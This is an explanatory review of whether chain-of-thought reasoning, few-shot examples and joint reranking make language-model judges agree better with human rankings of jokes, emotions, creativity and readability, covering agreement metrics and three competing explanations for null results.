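# Whether chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting improve language models' subjective judgments

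## Subjective ranking tasks and how models are asked to do them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to a written instruction called a prompt. Many of the tasks people give them have answers that anyone can check, such as doing a sum or writing a program that runs. People also ask them to grade and rank jokes, stories, drawings, arguments and research ideas, which sensible readers may rank differently. A language model that scores or compares texts, images or other models' outputs is called an LLM judge. Developers use LLM judges to evaluate other models automatically and to supply feedback for training them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges, attributes much of the recent interest in them to these two uses.

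A model judge is useful to the extent that its rankings agree with human ones, which depends partly on the prompt. Users commonly add to a plain prompt by asking the model to reason before it gives a verdict, supplying examples with written guidelines, or showing it all the candidates together. The first two became known mostly for improving results on arithmetic and factual questions, and they may not work as well on jokes. Prompting also matters to people who test what models can do, since their results depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability.

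### What makes a ranking subjective

A task is subjective when informed people can reasonably disagree about the answer, so researchers score the model against a summary of human opinions. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, define their tasks (labelling the emotions and moral values in a text) in nearly the same way, with "crowd truth" in place of ground truth. Difficulty alone does not make a task subjective. Students may disagree about a hard geometry problem, but then some of them are wrong. A reader who dislikes a popular joke isn't mistaken, but a model that ranks jokes as that reader does will score lower.

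The simplest way to build a reference ranking is to collect votes. In *Memes-as-Replies*, Kohita and Yoshioka (2026) paired 250 invented social media posts with 400 panels from a Japanese manga and had five crowdworkers mark each of the 100,000 pairs as funny or not funny. A pair's reference score is the share of the five who chose "funny". The researchers had considered finer scales, but pilot raters could not distinguish degrees of funniness consistently, and the greater mental effort of ranking seemed to make the labels worse.

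Even on the easy question, the raters hardly agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.022. Kohita and Yoshioka point out that all five raters gave the same answer on 20.4% of pairs, but this is weak evidence of agreement. A panel picked at random scores about 0.255, and five raters who each answered "funny" at random with that probability would be unanimous on about 23% of pairs. Such disagreement limits how well any predictor can score, a limit called the noise ceiling.

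Ratings from more people give a steadier summary of opinion. Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in captions, and an online crowd rates them "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny". A caption gets anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand ratings, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models. The number probably varies because of the rating system, which *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) describes as bandit-based. Bandit algorithms direct raters towards items that still look promising, so captions near the top of the ranking tend to have more ratings than those near the bottom. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) treats the magazine's editors and the crowd as two audiences with distinct preferences, so a model could predict one audience's preferences well and the other's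 badly.

Researchers can also collect whole rankings. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content* (2023), Ji, Gong and colleagues had three annotators independently rank five chatbot answers to the same request, then averaged the three rankings.

Researchers can also ask people only which of two items is better. People tend to agree more on these comparisons than on absolute grades, which is one reason *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), a study of judging search results, gives for using them. The Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into scores by giving each item a positive strength *s*, so that item *i* beats item *j* with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, and sorting the items by strength gives the ranking. *HumorRank* (2026) applies this method to joke-writing models, with an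 LLM instead of people judging each comparison.

### One set of jokes in three formats

Take five short jokes:

- A. My gym charges me every month. I think of it as a fine.
- B. My fridge has joined a gym. One of us had to.
- C. I bought a self-help book. It sat on the shelf and helped itself.
- D. My cat has a favourite chair. It is the one I am in.
- E. A clock walks into a bar. It was about time.

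A researcher can put them to a model in pointwise, pairwise or listwise form.

| Format | What the prompt asks | Prompts needed for five jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | How funny is joke A, from 1 to 5? | 5 |
| Pairwise | Which is funnier, joke A or joke B? | 10, or 20 with each pair in both orders |
| Listwise | Order jokes A to E from funniest to least funny. | 1 |

In pointwise scoring, the number of prompts grows only in proportion to the number of items. But the model has nothing to compare the joke with, and a five-point scale leaves many ties. Pairwise judgment lets the model compare two items directly, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) credits this with better agreement with people. However, comparing every pair of the 400 manga panels for a single post would take 79,800 prompts. A sorting algorithm could skip most of those if the choices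 were consistent, but LLM judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Length and tone also influence pairwise choices more than pointwise scores, in both people and models.

A model may also favour whichever item comes first. For pairs, the usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a preference only if both answers agree, as *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* does. Listwise prompts give the model the most context, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that position bias grows stronger in long lists. They also have no similarly simple remedy, since even five jokes have 120 possible orders.

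The choice of items affects difficulty as much as the format does. A common test with the *New Yorker* captions, which *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* also uses, pairs a top-ten caption with one ranked between 1000 and 1009. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reached about 70% on pairwise caption tests. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* makes the task harder by mixing one top-ten caption with the captions ranked 1000 to 1009 and asking for the funniest, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from one in two to about one in eleven.

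### The plain prompt and the three additions

A zero-shot prompt states the task and gives no solved examples. For joke A it might read:

> Rate how funny most readers would find this joke, from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny). Reply with the number only. Joke: "My gym charges me every month. I think of it as a fine."

Prompt type and judgment format are separate choices. Kohita and Yoshioka's prompt is also zero-shot, but they list all the candidate panels and tell the model to choose the funniest reply to a post and output only an ID.

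Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting instructs the model to write out reasoning before its verdict:

> Rate how funny most readers would find this joke, from 1 to 5. First explain step by step what the joke sets up, where the surprise comes and who might not laugh. Then give the number on the last line. Joke: "My gym charges me every month. I think of it as a fine."

A few-shot prompt includes a few items with their human ratings or rankings. Researchers often add guidelines, which are written criteria or definitions of the levels, and where possible they use the ones the human raters had:

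> A rating of 1 means almost nobody would smile, 3 means most would smile, and 5 means most would laugh aloud. Forty readers gave "What is brown and sticky? A stick." an average rating of 2.4. They gave "My plants and I have an understanding. I forget them and they die." an average of 3.6. Now rate this joke: "My gym charges me every month. I think of it as a fine."

Joint reranking takes a shortlist and reorders it by showing the model all the candidates in one prompt:

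> These five jokes scored highest in a first round. Read all five, compare them with one another, and list their letters from funniest to least funny. (Jokes A to E follow.)

A method that takes less compute than the reranking usually produces the shortlist. In one experiment, Kohita and Yoshioka used an embedding model to find the panels closest in meaning to a post, and a language model then chose the funniest of those. An embedding model converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Joint reranking is therefore a listwise judgment over candidates that have already been filtered, which may resemble one another more than a random set would.

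### Where the expectation of better answers came from

Before 2020, the usual way to fit a language model to a new task was to train it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put solved examples, typically 10 to 100 of them, into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-3 without changing the model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They thought large training sets were hard to collect for tasks such as critiquing a short story, so they already hoped the method would help with subjective work. Chain-of-thought prompting began as a form of few-shot prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added worked reasoning to eight solved examples,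 which raised the share of GSM8K math word problems that Google's PaLM model solved from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and the same sentence helped with date puzzles and with tracking shuffled objects.

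The same instruction worked on so many tasks without rewording that it seemed to draw on some general ability. Wei and colleagues suggested that the method might apply, at least in principle, to any task that people can solve through language, which includes judging a joke. However, they expected the largest gains on problems that need several steps, and PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step arithmetic problems with or without the reasoning, though it had little room to improve. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, adding Kojima and colleagues' sentence to the prompt lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Ranking jokes may have more in common with that test than with a math word problem.

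Many recent models reason even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, because their developers trained them to do so. This is called native reasoning, as opposed to prompted reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one way to produce it. The company trained a first version of the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. It rewarded correct final answers in a prescribed layout and gave the model no human reasoning to copy. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rewards came from tasks in mathematics, code and logic, where a fixed rule can check the answer. No such rule exists for funniness, and for open-ended requests DeepSeek-AI later used a separate model trained to predict which answer is preferable.

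Some models reason before answering without being asked, which complicates experiments on chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, users can set the amount of reasoning, on some models from "none" up to "xhigh", and GPT-5.5 defaults to medium. An older OpenAI guide, *Reasoning best practices*, advises against asking such models to think step by step, because the request is unnecessary and sometimes hinders them. It also recommends trying a prompt without examples first. If a researcher compares "CoT" with "no CoT" on a model of this type with its reasoning switched on, the model reasons in both conditions, and only the request to reason differs. A null result would therefore provide little evidence about the value of reasoning itself.

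### Measuring agreement with people

Suppose readers' average ratings put the five jokes in the order A B C D E, and a model ranks them B A C E D. The model has swapped the first two and the last two.

Spearman's rho compares positions. For *n* items without ties, with *d* the difference between an item's two positions,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here A, B, D and E are each off by one place and C is in its place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated orders.

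Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model orders as people do. If a model ranks five jokes, which make ten pairs, and orders two pairs wrongly, its accuracy is 80%. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total, which here is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, tau is always twice the accuracy minus one, so the two measures give the same information on different scales. A reader comparing experiments therefore has to check which measure each one reports.

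A small set also makes a high rho more likely by chance. Eight of the 120 possible orders of five jokes have a rho of 0.8 or more, so a model that ranked the jokes at random would score at least 0.8 one time in fifteen. Researchers therefore average over many sets.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) penalises mistakes near the top of the list more than mistakes near the bottom, whereas rho and tau treat them alike. To calculate it, divide each item's reference score by log₂(position + 1), add up the results, and divide the sum by the same sum for the perfect order. If jokes A to E have reference scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the model's order scores 6.91 out of a possible 7.32, an nDCG of 0.94. Swapping A and B in the perfect order lowers nDCG by about 0.05, while swapping D and E lowers it by less than 0.01. The model's 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because a random order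 of these five jokes averages 0.81 and even the exact reverse scores 0.61. Many researchers count only the first few places, as in nDCG@5, and the random baseline can then be far lower. For the manga panels, where five places must be filled from 400 candidates, Kohita and Yoshioka give a random baseline of 0.271.

The choice of measure can decide which prompt looks better. Ji and colleagues had ChatGPT rank five answers to mathematics questions. Its ranking correlated more closely with the human ranking when it saw the answers together (rho = 0.51) than when it scored them one at a time (rho = 0.35). But it matched the human first choice more often when it scored them one at a time (59% versus 43%). Ties at the top of the five-point scale may explain part of this reversal.

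## Three views of what a prompt can change

Suppose a researcher adds reasoning or examples to a prompt, and the model's ranking of jokes comes no closer to the human one. There are three common explanations. The prior view is that the model already has something like an opinion about which jokes are funny, and the prompt only retrieves it. The method view is that the researcher asked for the wrong kind of reasoning or left out criteria that would have helped. The ratings view is that readers disagree so much about the jokes that there is little left to predict.

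Someone who holds the prior view would stop rewriting prompts and train the model on human ratings, while someone who holds the method view would keep rewriting. On the ratings view, neither approach will help much without more ratings. More than one view can be true of the same task, and one research group has published evidence for both the prior view and the ratings view.

### The model's prior decides

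In statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is what they believe afterwards. When a language model reads a few-shot prompt, the evidence is the link between the example texts and their human labels. According to the "prior" view, this link has little effect on the model's answers. The examples show the model what kind of task it faces, and it answers much as it would have anyway.

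In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with randomly chosen labels and found that performance hardly fell. Other researchers later found larger drops when the prompt contained more of these examples. Most of this work used simple tasks, such as telling positive from negative sentiment. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tested a more subjective task, picking all the emotions that a social media post expresses. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did essentially no better with human labels in the prompt than with random ones. The researchers then replaced the human labels with the model's own earlier guesses and scored it against those guesses. Its score almost doubled, so it could follow a labelling scheme that matched its prior knowledge. They describe the pull of this prior knowledge as stronger in larger models.

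In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, the same group, Chochlakis and colleagues, tested whether reasoning could move a model away from its prior judgments. They used 100 comments from each of two Reddit collections, one labeled for six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority, and the other for emotions, which they grouped into seven clusters. For every example in the prompt, two experts independently wrote a chain of reasoning that led from the text to its labels. The main runs used one expert's reasoning, and the other's served as a check. They tested four models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 series and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Each model's prompts contained 5 or 15 examples with reasoning, or 5, 25 or 45 without it.

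To estimate a model's prior, the researchers shuffled the prompt by drawing its texts, reasoning and labels independently, so a comment about a football match might come with reasoning about a divorce and the label "fear". A model can't learn the human labelling scheme from such a prompt, so its answers to new comments serve as an estimate of its prior. The researchers then compared the model's answers to the proper prompt with the human labels and with its answers to the shuffled prompt. If the answers are closer to the shuffled-prompt answers than to the human labels, the difference measures the prior's influence.

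One of their similarity measures, the Jaccard score, divides the number of labels that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If the human labels for a comment are anger and fear, and the model answers anger and sadness, the two sets share one label out of three and score 0.33. If the model also answers anger and sadness to the shuffled prompt, its two answers score 1, and the pull on this comment is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

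Reasoning did not improve results on moral values. On emotions, it greatly helped the smallest model but hardly helped the best ones. The larger models' answers were also notably closer to their answers to shuffled prompts than to the human labels. Shuffling the reasoning changed the less capable models' answers more, which suggests that these models had made some use of it.

The experts also read the models' reasoning. They judged 99% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning on moral values relevant and plausible with a proper prompt, and 81% with a shuffled one. For emotions, the figures were 95% and 89%. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that the model was supplying its own habitual reasoning, since the shuffled examples gave it nothing sensible to imitate. But on moral values, the share of labels that followed from the model's reasoning fell from 87% to 48% when the prompt was shuffled, which fits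 this conclusion less well. The model may have copied the mismatch between reasons and labels in the shuffled examples, in which case it did learn something from them.

The measure of pull also has a problem. Both sets of answers come from the same model, while the human labels contain the raters' disagreements. Even if a model had learned all it could from the examples, its answers might therefore match each other more closely than they matched the labels. But disagreement can't explain the whole gap. Demux, a much smaller model that the group trained on labelled data, scored over 50% higher than the language models on the emotion labels in the earlier study. The labels therefore contained a pattern that the prompted models had missed.

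The results are a weak guide to how current models rank jokes. None of the six models had native reasoning, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The samples were small, the researchers used one prompt template, and they ran the Llama models in a compressed form. The task was labelling rather than ranking. If a model's strong prior about jokes happens to agree with most readers, a prompt that leaves its judgments unchanged does no harm.

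### When reasons displace an impression

The prior view explains why asking for reasoning might change nothing, but not why it might make a judgment worse. An experiment with strawberry jam suggests one way it could. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among jams with the ratings of trained experts. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The students who wrote about their subject agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was only 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

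The proposed explanation is that people cannot always tell why they like something, so they write down reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to fit. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who likes a Monet painting but, when asked why, can only think that the colours are a little unpleasant and that haystacks are dull. In the paper's experiment, 43 students rated five posters and took one home. Among those who had not given reasons, 95% chose an art poster over a humorous one, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others. This partly answers the researchers' own objection to the jam study, that nobody has to like the jam that experts like.

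In a second study, Wilson and Schooler asked some students to evaluate every attribute of a set of university courses. Those students became more moderate in their judgments and distinguished less between the courses. An LLM judge that scores each joke on originality, timing and wording might likewise give most jokes a middling total, which would make them harder to rank.

The human evidence is less solid than its fame suggests. According to the MIT Press Reader, most students tasted all five jams before they gave their reasons, so they may have forgotten some of the tastes. They may also have wanted their ratings to look consistent with their reasons. An experiment with almost 400 participants did not support a related claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought.

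Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether tasks on which thinking in words makes people worse also cause trouble for models. They adapted six such tasks from psychology, and on three of them CoT prompting clearly lowered performance:

- In the first, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. CoT lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 87.5% to 64.4%, where guessing would give 50%.
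- In the second, a model had to find a person's face among five similar ones. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and all five other models also did worse.
- In the third, a model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles by repeated guessing. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list on average without CoT and 12.5 with it.

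The vehicle task looks most like the jam study. With CoT, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight vehicles out of ten, the number that the easily stated rule gets right. These effects are unusually large. Liu and colleagues drew random sets of 50 comparisons from 378 earlier tests of CoT, and in 100,000 draws the average drop was never larger than in their own results.

The argument may not carry over to jokes, because strings, faces and licence plates have right answers. CoT mostly helped on the task closest to a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues gave models 320 statements about four apartments and had them choose the best one, using GPT-4o's estimates of an average tenant's reactions as the reference. CoT raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 50% to 62% when the apartments were close in quality, and from 81% to 95% when one was clearly better. People do badly at this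 task when they deliberate, probably because they forget most of the statements, whereas the model has them all in its prompt and can add them up. But funniness is unlikely to be a sum of separate features.

When Liu and colleagues explicitly told a model in the vehicle task to match licence plates, it learned as fast with CoT as without. The earlier reasoning had failed because it took the wrong form, as the method view would predict.

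### The method was wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Conversation*, argue that subjective tasks, unlike arithmetic problems, have no agreed steps to an answer because they depend on interpretation and emotional response. People often work out what a remark means by talking about it, so the researchers had models write a conversation instead of a step-by-step argument.

With this prompt, the model picks out keywords from the question, writes a short dialogue in which people use them, and then answers with the help of the dialogue. One prompt covers all three steps, so the method needs no extra calls to the model. In one example, the question is whether "Joseph is very kind" is a fair paraphrase of "Joseph has the heart of a lion". When a model reasoned step by step, it missed the metaphor and answered wrongly. In the dialogue version, Sarah tells Amy that Joseph has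 the heart of a lion, Amy asks what she means, and Sarah explains that he is kind and brave. The model then gave the expected answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks, including sarcasm, dark humour, political attitudes and social norms. The table gives the average scores, out of 100, for prompts without examples.

| Prompt | OpenChat 3.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
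| Direct question | 61.3 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 63.4 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| Recall relevant passages, then answer | 66.0 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Simulated dialogue | 70.6 | 68.9 | 78.2 |

The ordinary request for reasoning added only one or two points, much as the prior view would predict, while the dialogue added six to ten. The dialogue also helped in few-shot prompts. On four tasks with three examples each, GPT-4 averaged 63.1 with labelled examples alone, 68.3 when the examples included reasoning and 71.7 when they included dialogues. The gain doesn't seem to come from writing more text, since prompts that had the model play several roles or pose as an expert led to answers at least as long but did not help consistently, and dialogues of three or more turns did worse than shorter ones.

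This is good evidence that the form of reasoning can matter, but weaker evidence about taste. Several of the twelve tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or spotting an anachronism, have right answers, and none involves ranking. In the dark humour task, the model judges whether a text is meant as a joke, not how funny it is. GPT-4 scored 65.0% on this task with the direct question, 66.25% with step-by-step reasoning and 67.5% with the dialogue. All scores on the task are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that it has 80 items. If so, GPT-4 got only one more item right with the dialogue than with step-by-step reasoning. Some of GPT-4's largest gains were on comparisons of American and Chinese social norms, where a dialogue may bring up useful cultural background.

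Research on people also suggests that whether reasoning helps depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that thinking about reasons made judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. Recent results for models are similarly mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about social intent by letting the model reconsider an overly literal first reading. On some other questions, including ones about everyday physics, it sometimes led the model away from a correct first answer.

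*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines how models answer questions about what other people believe or intend. Models failed more often when they reasoned longer, and they often worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. They did better when the researchers limited the length of the reasoning or had them think through the question before matching their answer to the options. An LLM judge could have the same problem if it picks a joke first and then finds reasons for the choice.

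The method view also covers prompts that leave out the raters' criteria. If the judges of a joke contest mark down jokes they have heard before, a one-sentence guideline can lead the model to rank old jokes lower. Guidelines help less when raters don't know what makes them laugh. If the jam study is right, raters may also misdescribe their own standard, and a model that followed their description closely would still rank the jokes differently than the raters do.

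The method view's main weakness is that it is hard to refute. After any failed prompt, its defenders can say that a better one exists. To test the view, someone has to name a suitable form of reasoning in advance and try it on new items. Choosing the best of twenty prompts on the same hundred jokes is not a fair test, because one prompt will probably look good by luck.

### The human ratings are the limit

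A reference ranking based on a few votes partly reflects who happened to vote. Suppose each joke is rated by three different readers. Two of those who rate the joke about the self-help book love puns, and two of those who rate the joke about the clock hate them. A few-shot prompt would then contain one pun marked funny and another marked unfunny. No rule about puns fits both examples, and a model can't work out by reasoning which readers voted.

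The ratings view holds that this kind of accident explains many null results, whatever the researcher added to the prompt. The manga raters in Kohita and Yoshioka's study, who agreed no more often than chance, are an extreme case. Better prompts can't make such ratings much more predictable, but averaging over more raters or predicting one person's taste at a time can.

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, who proposed the prior view, tested this explanation on their own results in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024). They suspected that pooled labels contradicted one another, so that models treated the link between texts and labels as noise. They used the same kinds of comments about emotions and moral values, kept the examples and their order fixed, and changed only the labels, which came from either one of eleven raters or the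 pooled judgment.

Without reasoning in the prompt, the models predicted most individual raters' labels better than the pooled labels. The pooled labels fell at the 22nd percentile on average when ranked among the individual raters by how well the models predicted them. Raters who often disagreed with the majority tended to be easier to predict than those who usually agreed with it. But the models' priors were also closer to the frequent dissenters, so the contradictions in the pooled labels may not be the only reason for their low rank.

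One rater had a clear habit of choosing "authority" whenever a comment mentioned an authority figure, and the researchers described this pattern in the reasoning they wrote for the examples. They then used F1 to measure how well the models applied the label. F1 is 1 when a model finds every case and adds no false ones. F1 for "authority" was higher with the proper prompt than with a shuffled one in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt type. For Llama 3 70B with CoT, it rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This is some evidence that models can learn a standard from a prompt when it is consistent and clearly explained, which also fits the method view. But F1 for "equality", where the researchers had noticed no pattern, also rose in 9 of the 12 combinations, by about half as much on average. The clear pattern may therefore explain only part of the gain for "authority".

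Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that pooling is one cause of poor performance but not the main one, because Demux still beat all the language models on the pooled labels. They note that their evidence is correlational and that each test set had at most 100 comments.

The ratings view has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, models already agree with people about as well as anything could, so no method will bring much improvement. The success of Demux rules this out for the emotion labels, though not for every set of jokes. In the weak version, disagreement among raters lowers every score and makes real improvements look smaller. This is probably true of almost any subjective task, and it means a small study can easily miss a prompt that works.

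### Where the views part

A single failed prompt is consistent with all three views, so telling them apart takes other observations. If a trained model does much better than a prompted one on the same ratings, the ratings were not what limited the prompted model. But this result doesn't distinguish the prior view from the method view, because training could replace a model's opinions or teach it criteria that the prompt left out. Shuffling the labels and varying the form of reasoning test the difference between those two views more directly. The predictions in the table are for each view on its own.

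| Question | Prior view | Method view | Ratings view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does reasoning before the verdict help? | Hardly, especially in large models. It may hurt if stated reasons displace a sound impression. | A general request adds little, but a form of reasoning that suits the task helps. | Only on items where raters largely agree. |
| Do examples and guidelines help? | Hardly. Random labels work almost as well as real ones. | Yes, if the raters' criteria can be stated or the examples show them clearly. | Pooled labels help little. Labels from one consistent rater help more. |
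| Does joint comparison help? | Hardly, because the same opinions decide the order. | Yes, if seeing the alternatives reveals differences that separate scoring misses. | Only if the model is still below the noise ceiling. |
| What happens when the human ratings are more reliable? | The model stays well below the ceiling, whatever the prompt. | The gap to the ceiling remains with a plain prompt and shrinks with a suitable one. | Measured agreement rises with no change to the prompt. |
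| Does training on human ratings help? | Yes, even where every prompt has failed. | Yes, but a good prompt achieves much of the same gain. | Hardly, unless the ratings become more reliable. |

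## Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

CoT prompting seems to help mainly with mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answers from 110 papers. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, scores averaged 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

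Sprague and colleagues conclude that writing out steps mainly helps a model carry out calculations. Ranking jokes involves little calculation, so if they are right, CoT should have only a small effect there. The few papers on grading in their survey had mixed results. CoT greatly improved dialogue evaluation in one, which used a private dataset, but did not improve essay scoring in two others.

The effect also depends on the model. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. Compared with a request to answer directly, "Think step by step" improved the average scores of models without native reasoning by between 4.4% (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5% (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash). Among models with native reasoning,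 two improved by about 3% and one got worse by 3.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting also made some models less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered notably fewer questions correctly in all 25 trials when told to think step by step.

These comparisons are difficult because models sometimes reason even when asked for only the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found reasoning in 6% of short replies to such requests on a set of questions whose answers are names. Looking only for long replies would have found just 13% of the replies with reasoning. When some replies in the "no CoT" condition contain reasoning, the comparison understates how much CoT helps.

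Comparing reasoning models with different models that don't reason is also risky. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) did this and concluded that reasoning made models worse at emotional support, partly because the reasoning models gave too much advice. It retracted the claim after 11 tests that switched reasoning on and off within the same models found no effect. The same caution applies to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which found almost no correlation (r = 0.08) between models' reasoning ability and their accuracy in predicting creative-writing preferences.

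### Creativity ratings with reasoning on and off

In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) had three models with native reasoning rate the same pictures from 1 to 5, once with reasoning and once without, changing nothing else. The pictures were 992 images that the image generator DALL-E 3 had made from people's ideas, and 1,500 sketches in which people had turned an incomplete shape into a drawing. Trained raters had scored both sets for creativity. The prompts contained no examples and asked for a single number. The table shows how closely the models' ratings correlated with the human ones.

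| Model | Pictures | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Generated images | 0.636 | 0.648 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | Generated images | 0.572 | 0.570 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Generated images | 0.637 | 0.562 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Sketches | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | Sketches | 0.462 | 0.444 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Sketches | 0.535 | 0.470 |

Reasoning before the verdict made Qwen worse and had no detectable effect on the other two models. Both of Qwen's losses are more than three times their approximate standard error, while the other four changes are all smaller than one standard error. The largest gain was 0.012 and the largest loss was 0.075.

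Reasoning first did change individual ratings. GLM-5v Turbo's ratings of the sketches with and without reasoning correlated at only 0.51, yet both sets agreed with people about equally well. Some of the changes may be variation between runs. But if reasoning caused the rest, it moved ratings away from the human ones about as much as towards them. The prior view, in which the model's existing opinion determines its rating, explains the lack of improvement better than it explains the changed ratings.

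Correctly identifying what a drawing shows, which reasoning might help a model do, made little difference to how well the models' ratings matched people's. The correlation with human ratings was 0.49 for sketches that the models identified correctly and 0.43 for those they got wrong. It was highest, at 0.55, for 82 sketches that people could not agree on. Orwig and Beaty suggest that people and models both judge such drawings by broader features, such as their composition.

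The researchers also removed all the digits from the models' reasoning and asked another model, which could not see the pictures, to guess each rating. Its guesses correlated at 0.82 with the real ratings. They treat this as evidence that the reasoning was not an after-the-fact justification, but a good justification would also make the rating easy to guess.

Models that wrote more about originality tended to rate a picture lower than people did, and models that wrote more about visual quality tended to rate it higher. Qwen wrote the most about quality, which might explain its loss on the generated images. This is a weaker explanation for its loss on the sketches, because only 3% of the sentences about sketches were about quality.

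### Native and prompted reasoning about reading levels

The strongest evidence in favour of reasoning comes from grading texts by reading level, which is less a matter of taste. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked models to assign texts to the levels that educators use. They sampled up to 567 texts from each of four collections: news articles rewritten for different US school grades (Newsela), articles at three levels for learners of English (OneStopEnglish), English texts for ages 7 to 16 (WeeBit) and Slovene textbooks for 13 school grades.

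In the direct condition, software allowed the models to write only a level. The researchers compared this with native reasoning in the two models that had it and prompted reasoning in the two that did not. They also tried a two-pass method on all four, in which the model analysed the text and was then given both the text and its analysis for scoring. The table gives the average change in Spearman's rho relative to direct scoring by the same models.

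| Method | Models | No examples | Average over 0 to 3 examples per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B | +0.176 | +0.136 |
| Prompted reasoning | phi-4, Gemma 3 27B | +0.040 | +0.006 |
| Two-pass analysis | All four | +0.058 | −0.004 |

The 0.040 is an average of the researchers' separate results for the two models. Native reasoning helped on all four collections. According to the paper's abstract, both CoT prompting and reasoning models brought significant improvements, but the results support this only for the reasoning models.

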